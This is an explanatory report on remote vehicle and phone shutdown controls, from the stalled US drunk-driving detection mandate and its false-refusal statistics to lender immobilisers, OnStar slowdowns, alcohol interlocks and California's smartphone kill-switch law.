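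A camera facing the driver can detect drunkenness only indirectly, by tracking gaze, blinking and eyelid closure. Software may combine these with signs from the car, such as lane drift or uneven speed. Many cars already have such cameras to detect drowsy or distracted drivers. But alcohol and tiredness can both make eyelids droop, and sunglasses or a face mask can block the camera's view. Signs such as lane drift take time to appear, and by then the car is already on the road.

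Stopping a moving car safely is much harder than keeping a parked one still. The car could slow to a crawl, halt in its lane, or steer itself to the shoulder if it has the equipment to change lanes. A car that halts in its lane may be hit from behind, and anyone who gets out will be walking along a road with traffic, possibly drunk.

A system that combines an alcohol sensor with a camera could cover some of these gaps. The camera could confirm that the hand on the start button belongs to the driver. Or a very sensitive alcohol sensor could activate the camera software, and the car would intervene only if the driver's behaviour also indicated impairment. A driver who had just used hand sanitiser could then still drive away.

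Carmakers have been trying to detect drunk drivers for decades. In the 1970s General Motors experimented with a ten-second steering test that the driver had to pass before the car would start. In 2007 Toyota announced a system with sweat sensors in the steering wheel and hoped to have it in cars by the end of 2009. In 2024 NHTSA asked the public for information about what had happened to Toyota's system.

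### A missed deadline and two reports

The January 2024 notice was an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", an optional early step in which an agency asks questions without proposing requirements. NHTSA asked dozens of questions, including how accurate a detector should be, whether drivers should get a second test, and whether there should be an emergency override for someone who had been drinking at a campsite and had to flee a wildfire. It also suggested starting with a blood-alcohol threshold of 0.15, almost twice the legal limit, because sensors would make fewer mistakes there. Nearly two-thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve levels that high, so this threshold would still cover most of them.

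The agency received more than 18,000 comments, about 3,000 of them unique, and missed the November 2024 deadline. That December, NHTSA told Congress that its researchers had reviewed 331 detection technologies and found no product on sale that could identify alcohol impairment while a person was driving. DADSS expected to have a breath sensor ready to license by the end of 2025, and carmakers would need another 18 to 24 months to build it into vehicles.

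In its next report, in February 2026, NHTSA told Congress that those findings had not changed materially. The DADSS sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public. Several states were testing sensors in government vehicles, but drivers had to direct a breath at them, so the sensors would not satisfy the law. Error rates near the legal limit remained "unacceptably high".

The agency also lacked a way to test compliance. Carmakers must know in advance whether a car will pass, so NHTSA needs a repeatable substitute for a drunk person. It has built a prototype that imitates an impaired driver's breath. The next step is to measure how conditions inside a vehicle affect the reading, but no production car has an alcohol sensor. Carmakers have little reason to install one before they know what the test will be, so they and NHTSA are to some extent waiting for each other.

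Carmakers also face some pressure from outside the mandate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features against impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA may include them in the information it gives car buyers. In mid-2026 Consumer Reports wrote that a few camera suppliers say their existing systems can detect intoxication, and that several models from Japanese manufacturers will have the feature. However, recognising obvious drunkenness is easier than telling a driver at 0.08 from one at 0.07, and a false warning light does less harm than a transmission locked by mistake.

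### How often an accurate detector would be wrong

Because most drivers are sober, even a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time can stop as many sober drivers as drunk ones from starting their cars.

If one trip in 200 has an impaired driver, then out of a million trips, 5,000 have an impaired driver and 995,000 a sober one. A detector that is 99.9 percent accurate for both groups would correctly stop 4,995 impaired drivers and wrongly stop 995 sober ones, so about 83 percent of its refusals would be correct. At 99 percent accuracy, it would stop 4,950 impaired drivers and 9,950 sober ones, and only about 33 percent of its refusals would be correct.

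One in 200 is probably too high. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, or about one in 1,800 of the country's 227 billion trips. The estimate relies on what people admit in surveys, so the true share may be higher. The table shows how much the answer depends on that share.

| Trips with an impaired driver | Detector accuracy | Impaired drivers stopped per million trips | Sober drivers stopped per million trips | Share of refusals that are correct |
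|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 99.9% | 4,995 | 995 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 99% | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,800 | 99.9% | 555 | 999 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,800 | 99% | 550 | 9,994 | 5% |

NHTSA warned of millions to tens of millions of errors a year from a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate. That figure counts instances, so one driver could account for several. It includes impaired drivers whom the detector misses, but 0.1 percent of 127 million impaired-driving episodes is only 127,000, so nearly all the errors would be wrongful refusals to start.

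NHTSA may even have understated the number. If detectors erred on 0.1 percent of the country's 227 billion annual trips, they would make about 227 million errors a year, roughly one for every licensed driver. The agency does not show how it reached its lower range, but that range would fit the first years of a mandate, when only a small share of cars would have a detector.

A second test could greatly reduce wrongful refusals. If a car refused to start only after two failed tests, and the errors were independent, a 99.9 percent accurate detector would wrongly stop a sober driver on only one trip in a million, or about 227,000 times a year, while still stopping 99.8 percent of impaired drivers. In practice, both errors would often have the same cause. Mouthwash that caused one false reading could cause another a few seconds later, and a camera that misread a driver's facial tremor might do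 so every morning. NHTSA asked in 2024 how to keep such errors from falling mainly on people with disabilities or chronic illnesses. An average of one wrongful refusal a year could greatly understate how often these drivers are refused.

### Lives saved and drivers stranded

Drunk driving kills enough people to justify considerable inconvenience. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all road deaths. The count fell slightly in 2024, to 11,904. NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a cause of 94 percent of such crashes and that the 2023 deaths cost society about $165 billion.

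Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the campaign group that has pushed hardest for the mandate, estimates that the mandate could save more than 10,000 lives a year, according to Kelley Blue Book's *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline*. That would be most current drunk-driving deaths, so the estimate could only hold once nearly every car on the road has a working detector that its owner has left connected. Because Americans keep their cars for many years, the benefit would be much smaller at first.

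Supporters also point to the interlocks that convicted drivers already use. According to the campaign group's figures, reported in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026), these devices blocked more than 336,000 attempts by impaired drivers to start a car in 2025 and 5.7 million since 2006. One person may account for many of those attempts, but the figures still show that many people will try to drive drunk even when they know a device is checking them, and that a machine can stop them. The figures are not evidence that a passive sensor could do the same.

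A rough calculation suggests that a detector would be worth having at 99.9 percent accuracy but might not be at 99 percent. NHTSA values a life saved at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year would be worth $141 billion. At 99.9 percent accuracy there would be 227 million wrongful refusals a year, which puts the benefit at about $620 for each. Most sober drivers whose car wouldn't start would lose less than that, in a late arrival or a taxi fare, although a few could lose far more. At 99 percent accuracy there would be ten times as many wrongful refusals, and the benefit would fall to about $62 for each. A driver who missed a shift could easily lose more than that. NHTSA knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9 percent.

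Critics tend to object more to the lack of any remedy than to the average cost. CBT News complained that no federal rule guarantees a locked-out driver an appeal, a set time for a reset or a review by a human. This is true, but partly because NHTSA has not proposed any rule, and the agency did ask about retests and overrides in 2024. Scott Perry, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, objects that the government would be shutting down people's cars "without due process".

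An override would address some of these fears, but it would also weaken the control, because a driver who just wants to get home from a bar could use it as easily as one fleeing a wildfire. NHTSA has raised the possibility of limiting the car's speed while the override is on, which would discourage routine use. The agency has also considered that someone correctly prevented from driving could be stranded alone late at night, at risk from crime or the cold.

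The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in its March 2024 comments to NHTSA that a mandate would fail the tests in the general safety law, and that the agency should aim for 100 percent accuracy. No sensor is perfect, so that standard would rule out any detector. Heritage's argument about public acceptance is stronger. NHTSA must consider whether the public will accept a device, because people who dislike it may disable it, and federal law does not stop owners from disconnecting safety equipment in their own cars. In the 1970s, enough owners disconnected the seat-belt interlock to erode its effect.

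The evidence on public opinion is more favourable than it was then. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that 63.4 percent of people surveyed supported the 2021 mandate, and 64.9 percent agreed that all new cars should have an automatic sensor to stop drivers over the limit. NHTSA was encouraged by this, though it called the survey relatively small. Supporters may also change their minds if their own car wrongly stops them.

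### Votes in Congress and the position in late 2026

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has led two attempts to block the mandate by cutting off its funding. The first, an amendment, failed in the House in 2023 by 201 votes to 229. According to the blog post *New Cars Get MANDATORY KILL SWITCH by 2026* (2025), 199 Republicans and two Democrats voted for it, and 210 Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against it.

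The second attempt, in January 2026, failed by 164 to 268, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Massie got 37 fewer votes than on his first attempt, even though Republicans still controlled the House and warnings about kill switches were common on social media. Democrats did not have 268 seats, so dozens of Republicans must have voted to keep the mandate.

Perry introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would repeal the requirement, in February 2025. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to Dallas Express (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

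The mandate therefore still affects no car, and in late October 2026 Fix noted that NHTSA had not even formally proposed a regulation. Carmakers have nothing to comply with until the agency issues a final standard, which is due by 15 November 2027 if it uses the full extension. Kelley Blue Book confused the law with this standard when it told readers in 2026 that the law should take effect late that year or early in 2027. To meet the 2027 deadline, NHTSA would have to publish a proposal, take comments and settle on a test within about a year, for a sensor that nobody yet sells. It could miss this deadline without penalty, as it did the first.

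### Why each mandate stopped

The seat-belt interlock was technically easy, because a switch in the buckle can detect whether the belt is fastened. But it angered voters, and Congress ended the mandate within about a year of the first cars going on sale. Drunk-driving detection has more political support. The House has twice refused to defund it, and most people in the one survey approve of it, but NHTSA cannot write a standard yet because the sensors do not work well enough.

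The requirement that detection be passive connects the two problems. In 2021 Congress could have ordered a breath tube in every car, a technology that already works for convicted drivers. But every sober driver would then have had to blow into it before every trip, which is a greater nuisance than fastening a belt, and the reaction might well have been like the one in 1974. With a passive sensor, sober drivers don't have to do anything as long as the sensor is right. That makes the mandate much easier to defend politically, but the sensor has to be more accurate than engineers have managed to make it in eighteen years of work on DADSS.

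Technical readiness may therefore be only the first obstacle. The 2021 mandate has not yet stranded any drivers, and its opponents have had to campaign against a device that does not exist. When the House voted in 1974, by contrast, millions of people had already tried to start a car with an interlock.

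## Remote immobilisers used by lenders, carmakers and police

Some American cars have had a remote switch for years, though Section 24220, the drunk-driving mandate, does not require one. Lenders install them in cars bought on credit, and General Motors sells a service that lets call-centre staff slow down a stolen car. These switches spread through contracts with buyers. Neither the United States nor the European Union has required one in every new car.

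### Starter-interrupt devices on financed cars

A starter-interrupt device lets a lender keep a car from starting after the borrower misses a payment. Lenders use it mainly with subprime borrowers, whose credit history is too poor for an ordinary loan. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to such buyers if they agreed to have the device installed under the dashboard, according to ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. The device connected to the car's electronics and received commands over a pager network, according to iTnews' *Employee’s online attack immobilises almost 100 cars*. When a buyer fell behind, staff could use a web page to sound the horn or disable the ignition.

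A remote immobiliser allows a dealer to lend to riskier customers, because the dealer can press them to pay without sending someone to repossess the car. Customers consent to the device, but many find it hard to refuse because they have no other way to get a car loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer loans, says lenders "sometimes" require the devices but gives no number. Its *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) reports that in the first half of 2022 examiners found problems at some loan servicers, the companies that collect the payments. Errors in the servicers' own systems had activated devices in the cars of people who were not behind. Some borrowers could not start their cars, and others heard late-payment warning beeps each time they started theirs, often for several days. The CFPB thought the beeping might frighten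 people into leaving the car at home or tell bystanders that the driver owed money.

Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The CFPB concluded that the wrongful activations met this test, since borrowers had no control over the switch. The servicers had broken the law by using the devices in ways that the loan contracts did not allow, and the CFPB did not object to the devices themselves. The CFPB does not name the companies or say how many cars they disabled, so its findings cannot be used to calculate an error rate. But they show a kind of wrongful shutdown that better sensors would not prevent, because the devices worked properly and the error was in the lender's records.

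### The Austin case

In February 2010 Texas Auto Center laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed the employee's account on the immobiliser system. Soon afterwards, more than 100 of its customers found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. The dealership at first blamed mechanical trouble.

*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that, according to police, the former employee logged in with a colleague's password. A news report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) says the intruder first looked up particular customers by name, then found a database of all 1,100 customers who had the device and started working through it in alphabetical order. Car owners missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks. Police arrested the former employee on 17 March on a felony charge of breaching computer security,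 and the dealership reset its passwords and turned the system off.

The dealership had taken the obvious precaution of closing the account, but a single staff password still gave access to every customer's car, and apparently nothing limited how many cars one person could disable. The buyers had agreed to let the dealer stop their cars if they did not pay, though they were also relying on every employee to keep a password secret.

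### Stolen-vehicle slowdown

OnStar, General Motors' subscription service for emergencies and theft, has been able to slow stolen cars since about 2008. GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* and PursuitResponse, a website about police-chase technology, describe the procedure:

1. The owner reports the theft to the police and then contacts OnStar.
2. After confirmation that the car is stolen, OnStar helps the police find it.
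3. When the police say that conditions are suitable, an OnStar adviser sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power. The steering and brakes keep working, so the driver can pull over.
4. After an arrest, OnStar can restore power at the police's request.

OnStar can also block the ignition at the direction of the police, so that the thief cannot restart the car after turning it off.

No one party can easily misuse General Motors' arrangement, because the owner has to report a theft, the police have to choose the moment and the company has to send the signal. However, the company set these terms itself and could change them without a legislature's approval.

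OnStar slows stolen cars much less often than it finds them. In 2013 it slowed five to seven a month, or at most 84 a year, according to *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013). Over its first 17 years, OnStar helped find more than 59,000 stolen vehicles, an average of nearly 3,500 a year. Once the police know where a car is, they can usually recover it without slowing it remotely.

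### The European police plan

Police forces have wanted a remote stop that does not depend on the owner's subscription. In 2004 a British Home Office minister told Parliament that stopping a moving car remotely was technically possible but that a safe and secure method was "some way off". The minister also said that legal liability needed study, in response to a question about whether a thief would be liable if a stolen car crashed after someone immobilised it (Hansard, 2004).

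Ten years later, in January 2014, the civil-liberties group Statewatch revealed a more ambitious plan in *New police cooperation plan includes surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping technology* (2014). The European Network of Law Enforcement Technology Services (ENLETS), a group of police technology specialists that reports to a working party of EU governments, had drawn up a work programme for 2014 to 2020. One project was to develop a technical standard for remote-stopping technology that could be built into every car entering the European market. Britain was leading the work, according to Statewatch's *Police push ahead with remote vehicle stopping technology despite "Big Brother" concerns*.

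The reaction was hostile. In a survey of motorists by an insurance-comparison website, 47 percent thought the measure would lead to a "Big Brother state", 46 percent worried that the police would abuse it and 29 percent thought it could cause more accidents than it prevented. About a quarter said it would put them off buying a car, according to Statewatch's *Motorists say no to remote stopping in cars*. A commercial survey is weak evidence, but more respondents worried about misuse by the state or police than about accidents.

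Members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it knew about plans to stop vehicles remotely. On 1 April 2014 the Commission replied that it was "not aware of the plans" and was not working on anything similar (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2014). This seems inconsistent with Statewatch's report that the Commission had awarded €587,000 to the ENLETS project that included remote stopping. The Commission proposes EU laws, and may have meant only that it was not preparing one.

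The Commission gave the network another €500,000 for 2015, according to Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools*, but no EU requirement for a remote stop followed. The idea never became a bill, so no legislature voted it down. Even the committee of national officials that endorsed the work programme had stressed that no country had to take part or pay.

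### Engine immobilisers worked by the owner's key

The EU had already required a disabling control, the electronic engine immobiliser, in every new car by then, with far less controversy. An immobiliser blocks the car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. This prevents hot-wiring, once a common way to steal cars. The EU adopted the rule in November 1995 and applied it to all new passenger cars from October 1998. Australia followed in 2001 and Canada in 2007, and parts of both countries extended the requirement to cars already on the road.

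van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the European rule as a natural experiment. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. The rule depended on when a car was made and not on how likely thieves were to take it, so the two economists could compare theft rates for cars built before and after the change. They used Dutch records for 1995 to 2008, broken down by model, and allowed for thieves switching to older cars without the device, which many did.

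*The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 percent overall, a smaller effect than the 50 percent estimated in the earlier working paper. An immobiliser cost about €50, and it took 34 of them to prevent one theft, at a total cost of €1,700. The working paper put the cost per prevented theft slightly lower and judged it to be a fraction of the benefit to society.

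At first, thieves could get around an immobiliser only by stealing the key or hauling the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key, but this took preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked.

Many owners did not know that their car had an immobiliser. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that answers to a British survey from 2006–07 implied that 46 percent of cars had one, when the true figure must have been at least 70 percent. Drivers already used a key to start the car, so they did not have to do anything new, whereas the seat-belt interlock of 1974 made most drivers change their habits.

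### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

American states have also widely adopted the breath-tube interlock as a penalty for drunk driving. The device's alcohol limit is usually 0.02 to 0.04, well below the legal limit for driving. In 2001, three states required one for everybody convicted of drunk driving. By June 2026, 34 states and Washington, D.C. did, according to the Mothers Against Drunk Driving release *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026). Britain has been slower. In November 2026, experts there were calling for repeat offenders to be given the devices, according to Jervis's *Stop drink-drive repeat offenders with alcohol lock devices on their cars*.

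The strongest evidence that interlocks reduce reoffending is a randomised trial in Maryland, reported in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*. Researchers assigned 1,927 drivers with several alcohol offences to either a two-year interlock programme or the usual penalties. The interlock group's risk of another alcohol-related driving offence was 36 percent lower during the programme and 26 percent lower in the two years after it.

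This lasting effect is unusual. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, a review of the research, finds that most of the benefit normally ends once the interlock is removed. It also describes a study of 300 Canadian offenders. Blood, hair and urine tests showed that they drank as much as before while the interlock was on the car, but they had learned to keep their drinking separate from their driving.

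*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examines whether these laws make roads safer. It counts drunk drivers in fatal crashes from 2001 to 2019 in every state except California, and uses fatal crashes without a drunk driver to control for traffic, safer cars and other changes.

| Who must have an interlock | Drunk drivers in fatal crashes, compared with no law |
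|---|---|
| Repeat offenders | 9% fewer |
| Repeat offenders and those with very high alcohol levels | 20% fewer |
| All offenders | 26% fewer |

The 26 percent reduction is surprisingly large for a device that only convicted drivers have, particularly since the review found that only about one offender in five installs it. Teoh and colleagues suggest that fear of getting an interlock may deter other people from driving drunk. But states that pass strict interlock laws may also police drunk driving harder, which could explain some of the reduction. The study could not measure differences in policing.

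### The Intoxalock outage of March 2026

Even an interlock can depend on a company far from the car. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026). On 14 March 2026 it suffered a cyberattack and paused some of its systems. Its interlocks stop working unless a service centre recalibrates them regularly, in some Connecticut cases every 25 to 30 days. With the systems down, Intoxalock could not recalibrate the devices, so sober drivers whose appointments fell due could not start their cars.

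Intoxalock estimated that 7 to 10 percent of its roughly 6,000 Connecticut customers, or about 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration during the first week, according to CT Mirror (2026). The same share nationwide would be 10,500 to 15,000 customers, but not all of them would have lost the use of their cars, because the company began offering ten-day extensions on 18 March. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the number unable to drive in the thousands. Normal service resumed on 22 March, and Intoxalock promised to cover customers' direct costs.

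The calibration deadline has the same effect as the expiring licence in offline licensing for AI chips. These cars stopped because the company could not renew their permission to run, without anyone sending a command to stop. The deadline exists for a good reason, since an interlock that kept working without calibration would become less accurate and easier to neglect. But a longer, automatic grace period would have kept most of these drivers on the road.

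Anti-theft devices can also create new risks. In July 2026, Knutsson reported a flaw in alarms that dealers had installed in 2.2 million vehicles (*KARR Bluetooth flaw exposes 2.2M cars to theft risk*). The flaw could let someone nearby unlock the car, and the fix was a software update.

### Consent, a prior offence or the owner's key

Each control that took hold gave drivers a reason to accept it or left them no grounds to object. Borrowers and OnStar subscribers signed a contract. Drivers with an alcohol interlock had committed an offence, and the interlock let them drive when the state could have banned them from driving altogether. Immobilisers went into everyone's car, but the owner held the key. The European plan had none of these features. It would have let the police remotely disable any driver's car, including the cars of people who had done nothing wrong and had not agreed to it.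 Drunk-driving detection under Section 24220 also lacks these features, although it doesn't let an outsider disable the car.

Of the three justifications, consent is the weakest protection against wrongful shutdowns. The borrowers in the CFPB's findings had signed contracts that forbade what happened to them, and the customers in Austin had agreed to a switch for one purpose and were harmed when it was used for another. A contract can make a remote switch lawful and let it spread without a vote, but the buyer still depends on the records, passwords and staff of whoever controls the switch.

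## Phone kill-switch laws

Phone theft locks leave control with the owner, as engine immobilisers do, but the owner can also activate them remotely. California and Minnesota passed laws requiring them in 2014. California's law is the clearest example of a government requiring a remote disable in an everyday product and companies then building and keeping it. Apple had a working version before either state acted, which made the requirement much easier to meet.

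Phone kill-switch laws were a response to robbery. Almost one in three American robberies in 2013 involved a phone, according to federal figures cited in *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (Collins, 2013). That June, San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, began pressing manufacturers to include a free kill switch in every phone. They expected thieves to lose interest in phones that nobody could use.

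### How activation lock works

Apple released Activation Lock in autumn 2013 as part of iOS 7, its phone software. AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* and the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which phone makers and carriers wrote for Minnesota's legislature, describe how it works:

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My iPhone, which links the phone to that account.
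2. After a theft, the owner can log in from another device to locate, lock or erase the phone.
3. If the thief erases the phone to sell it, the phone asks for the owner's username and password during setup, and Apple's server checks them.
4. Without the right password, setup stops. An owner who recovers the phone can enter the password and use it again.

The owner's remote commands reach the phone only if it has a connection, and some thieves wrap phones in foil to block the signal. The check at setup doesn't depend on those commands and applies to any phone linked to an account, even if the owner hasn't noticed the theft. In effect, an erased phone fails closed and stays unusable until the server accepts a password.

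Carriers already had a weaker tool, a blacklist of stolen phones' serial numbers. According to *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015), it did little because thieves could reprogram a phone with a different number or sell it in a country whose networks ignored the list. A 2012 industry report counted only eight countries where every carrier shared its blacklist daily. Activation Lock works abroad too, because Apple does the checking without the local carrier.

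### Why carriers refused and then agreed

In 2013 Samsung proposed selling its phones with a preloaded anti-theft program. Five American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, turned it down, Gascón told reporters. According to an email prosecutors had seen, Samsung had already installed the program on some phones and carriers had ordered its removal. Gascón accused the carriers of protecting the billions of dollars that customers paid them for theft insurance, a plausible motive that he inferred from their refusal. According to Phone Scoop, Schneiderman asked the carriers whether they had discussed the decision with one another or with Asurion, a phone insurer.

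The carriers' trade association, CTIA, objected that hackers could abuse a kill switch. In a June 2013 filing described by Computerworld, it assumed that a special text message would permanently disable the phone. The message's format could not stay secret because every operator would have to know it. An attacker could then go through phone numbers and disable each phone, including those of police officers and soldiers. Victims could not call for help, and owners who recovered their phones could not use them.

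This is a strong objection to a permanent switch that many companies can trigger. It is much weaker against Activation Lock, which the owner can reverse and which relies on a separate password for each account. With one stolen password, a hacker could lock that person's devices but not anyone else's.

On 15 April 2014 the industry "somewhat reversed course", as AP put it. In CTIA's *Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2014), manufacturers promised that new models made after July 2015 would have a free tool to erase the phone, lock it, prevent its reactivation and undo the lock. All five carriers agreed to allow the tool, and Asurion also signed.

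The threat of legislation probably helped bring about the industry's promise to offer a kill switch. Minnesota was about to pass a bill, and lawmakers in California, Illinois and New York were considering others. An Illinois state senator said in CTIA's announcement, "We got the kill switch technology solution we wanted." But the tool could be "preloaded or downloadable", so a company could keep its promise by offering an app that most customers never installed.

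### What the two laws required

Minnesota's law, passed in May 2014, required little more than the industry had offered. It does not require a kill switch, as MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotas?* (2014) pointed out. New smartphones must have antitheft functionality or be able to download it, free of charge, but the law does not define what that functionality must do. The wording was still in force in 2025, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025).

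California's bill, SB 962, was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) gives the argument for putting the lock on every phone. Thieves cannot tell which phones have a lock, so locks deter theft only if thieves expect nearly all phones to have one. The committee compared this to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80 to 95 percent of a population. Opponents, including CTIA, Sprint and T-Mobile, replied that a lock switched on by default would remove customers' choice and that separate state rules would cause problems for manufacturers.

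An early version of California's kill-switch bill failed in the state Senate because critics thought it covered too many kinds of device, according to Security Magazine's *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Bill Passes California Legislature* (2014). Lawmakers limited the bill to smartphones, and several manufacturers and carriers dropped their opposition. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch* that the law would have the features "automatically turned on", but the final text, *Senate Bill No. 962* (California Legislature, 2014), requires only that the phone prompt its owner to enable the lock during setup.

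| | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for new phones from July 2015 | A lock that survives a factory reset and blocks reactivation | Antitheft functionality, preloaded or downloadable |
| Default | A prompt during setup | Not specified |
| Owner opt-out | At any time | Not specified |
| Reversibility | The owner must be able to restore the phone | Not specified |
| Penalty | $500 to $2,500 per phone | None in the section itself |
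| Government use | Subject to the state's law on interrupting communications | Not specified |

The lock California requires must be able to stop calls, texts, browsing and apps, but it need not block 911 calls or emergency alerts. This exception addressed CTIA's worry that people would be unable to call for help. The fines apply to shops that knowingly sell phones without a compliant lock, and only public prosecutors can seek them. If somebody hacks the lock, the shop is not liable for the sale unless the manufacturer had already warned the shop of a flaw that nobody could fix. Customers can still sue on other grounds, such as false advertising.

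The law probably changed Android phones more than iPhones. Apple made Activation Lock a default feature with the iPhone 6 in autumn 2014, months before the deadline. Consumer Reports (2015) found that Android phones generally still had no built-in kill switch that June. Samsung had one on some models, but customers had to turn it on. According to the industry's report to Minnesota, Samsung planned to add it to more models "for compliance with state laws".

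### Did the locks reduce theft?

Police in several cities reported large falls in iPhone theft after Apple introduced Activation Lock. The Register (2015) gives the figures for San Francisco and New York, and for all smartphones in London. MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) gives London's iPhone figure. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* reports the other three, which are police data collected by the Wall Street Journal. The figures cover different periods, and London's 40 percent fall is measured from October 2013, shortly after Apple released the lock.

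| City | Change in iPhone thefts | Change in all smartphone thefts |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −40% | −27% |
| New York | −25% (robberies) | −16% |
| London | −24% | −40% |
| Austin | −17% | |
| Oakland | −11% | |
| Seattle | +32% | |

Advocates of the lock usually cited figures from the first three cities, whose officials were campaigning for kill switches. Thefts fell much less elsewhere, and in Seattle they rose. London's total phone thefts fell by 40 percent in a year when most Android phones had no such lock, so something else was probably also reducing theft there.

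San Francisco also has the closest thing to a comparison group. Thefts of Apple devices there fell by 38 percent while thefts of Samsung devices rose by 12 percent, according to police data in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014). The city's transit agency had hired more police and credited them with a 77 percent drop in smartphone thefts on its system. But extra patrols should have protected Samsung owners too, so they cannot easily explain why only Apple thefts fell.

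Some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones, in which case the lock partly moved the crime to other victims. That would strengthen the argument for requiring locks on every brand. But Samsung thefts could also have risen because more people owned Samsung phones, and the comparison covers one city over a short period. It is much weaker evidence than the Dutch study of immobilisers.

The effect of California's law is harder to separate from that of Apple's decision. Consumer Reports estimated that smartphone thefts nationwide fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*, but phones did not have to comply with the law until July 2015. These estimates are also rough, since the California committee's analysis gives both 1.6 million and 2.1 million for 2012. Gascón later credited the law with a 50 percent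 fall in San Francisco's smartphone thefts since 2013, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*, but by the city's earlier figures, more than half of that fall had happened by December 2014.

### Parts, exports and the dispute in Britain

Thieves can still sell a locked phone's screen, camera and other parts. Gascón thought some thieves also hoped that an older iPhone would be unlocked, or that they could defeat the lock. Farrell had warned that thieves might be able to reprogram any lock that an owner could reverse. A permanent switch would avoid that weakness, but phones that owners later recovered would be unusable.

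Theft has also become more organised. *Tackling device theft* (2025), a report from the GSMA, the mobile operators' international association, attributes this partly to the success of anti-theft measures. London's trade in stolen phones is worth £50 million a year, according to the city's mayor. Middlemen unlock some of the phones or break them up for parts, and gangs smuggle others abroad. London police also report that criminals increasingly pose as trusted organisations, or use threats, to get victims' passwords.

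British police therefore wanted manufacturers to do more. In June 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and members of a House of Commons committee pressed Apple and Google to deny their online services to any phone reported stolen. Apple worried that criminals would make false reports. The concern is reasonable because a block based on a report could disable an innocent owner's phone, whereas Activation Lock requires only the owner's password.

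In early 2026 Apple strengthened its protection worldwide and turned it on by default. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations of stolen phones fell by 60 percent. This is more direct evidence than theft counts, since it measures whether stolen phones return to use. In June police suggested that Apple might have "cracked" the problem, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Hate phone snatching?*

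Phone theft in London was already falling before Apple's change. Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives 81,439 thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, a drop of 12 percent. There were 39,793 between January and August 2026, 19 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Apple's update may have contributed to the faster decline, but police had also expanded their use of drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition. In October 2026 the force still wanted the government to consider a law to prevent companies from later weakening the protection.

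### Could police silence a protest?

In August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit train system cut mobile service in several downtown San Francisco stations for a few hours to disrupt a planned protest over a fatal shooting by its police. The shutdown led California to adopt Section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, which generally requires government agencies to get a court order before interrupting communications, except in emergencies.

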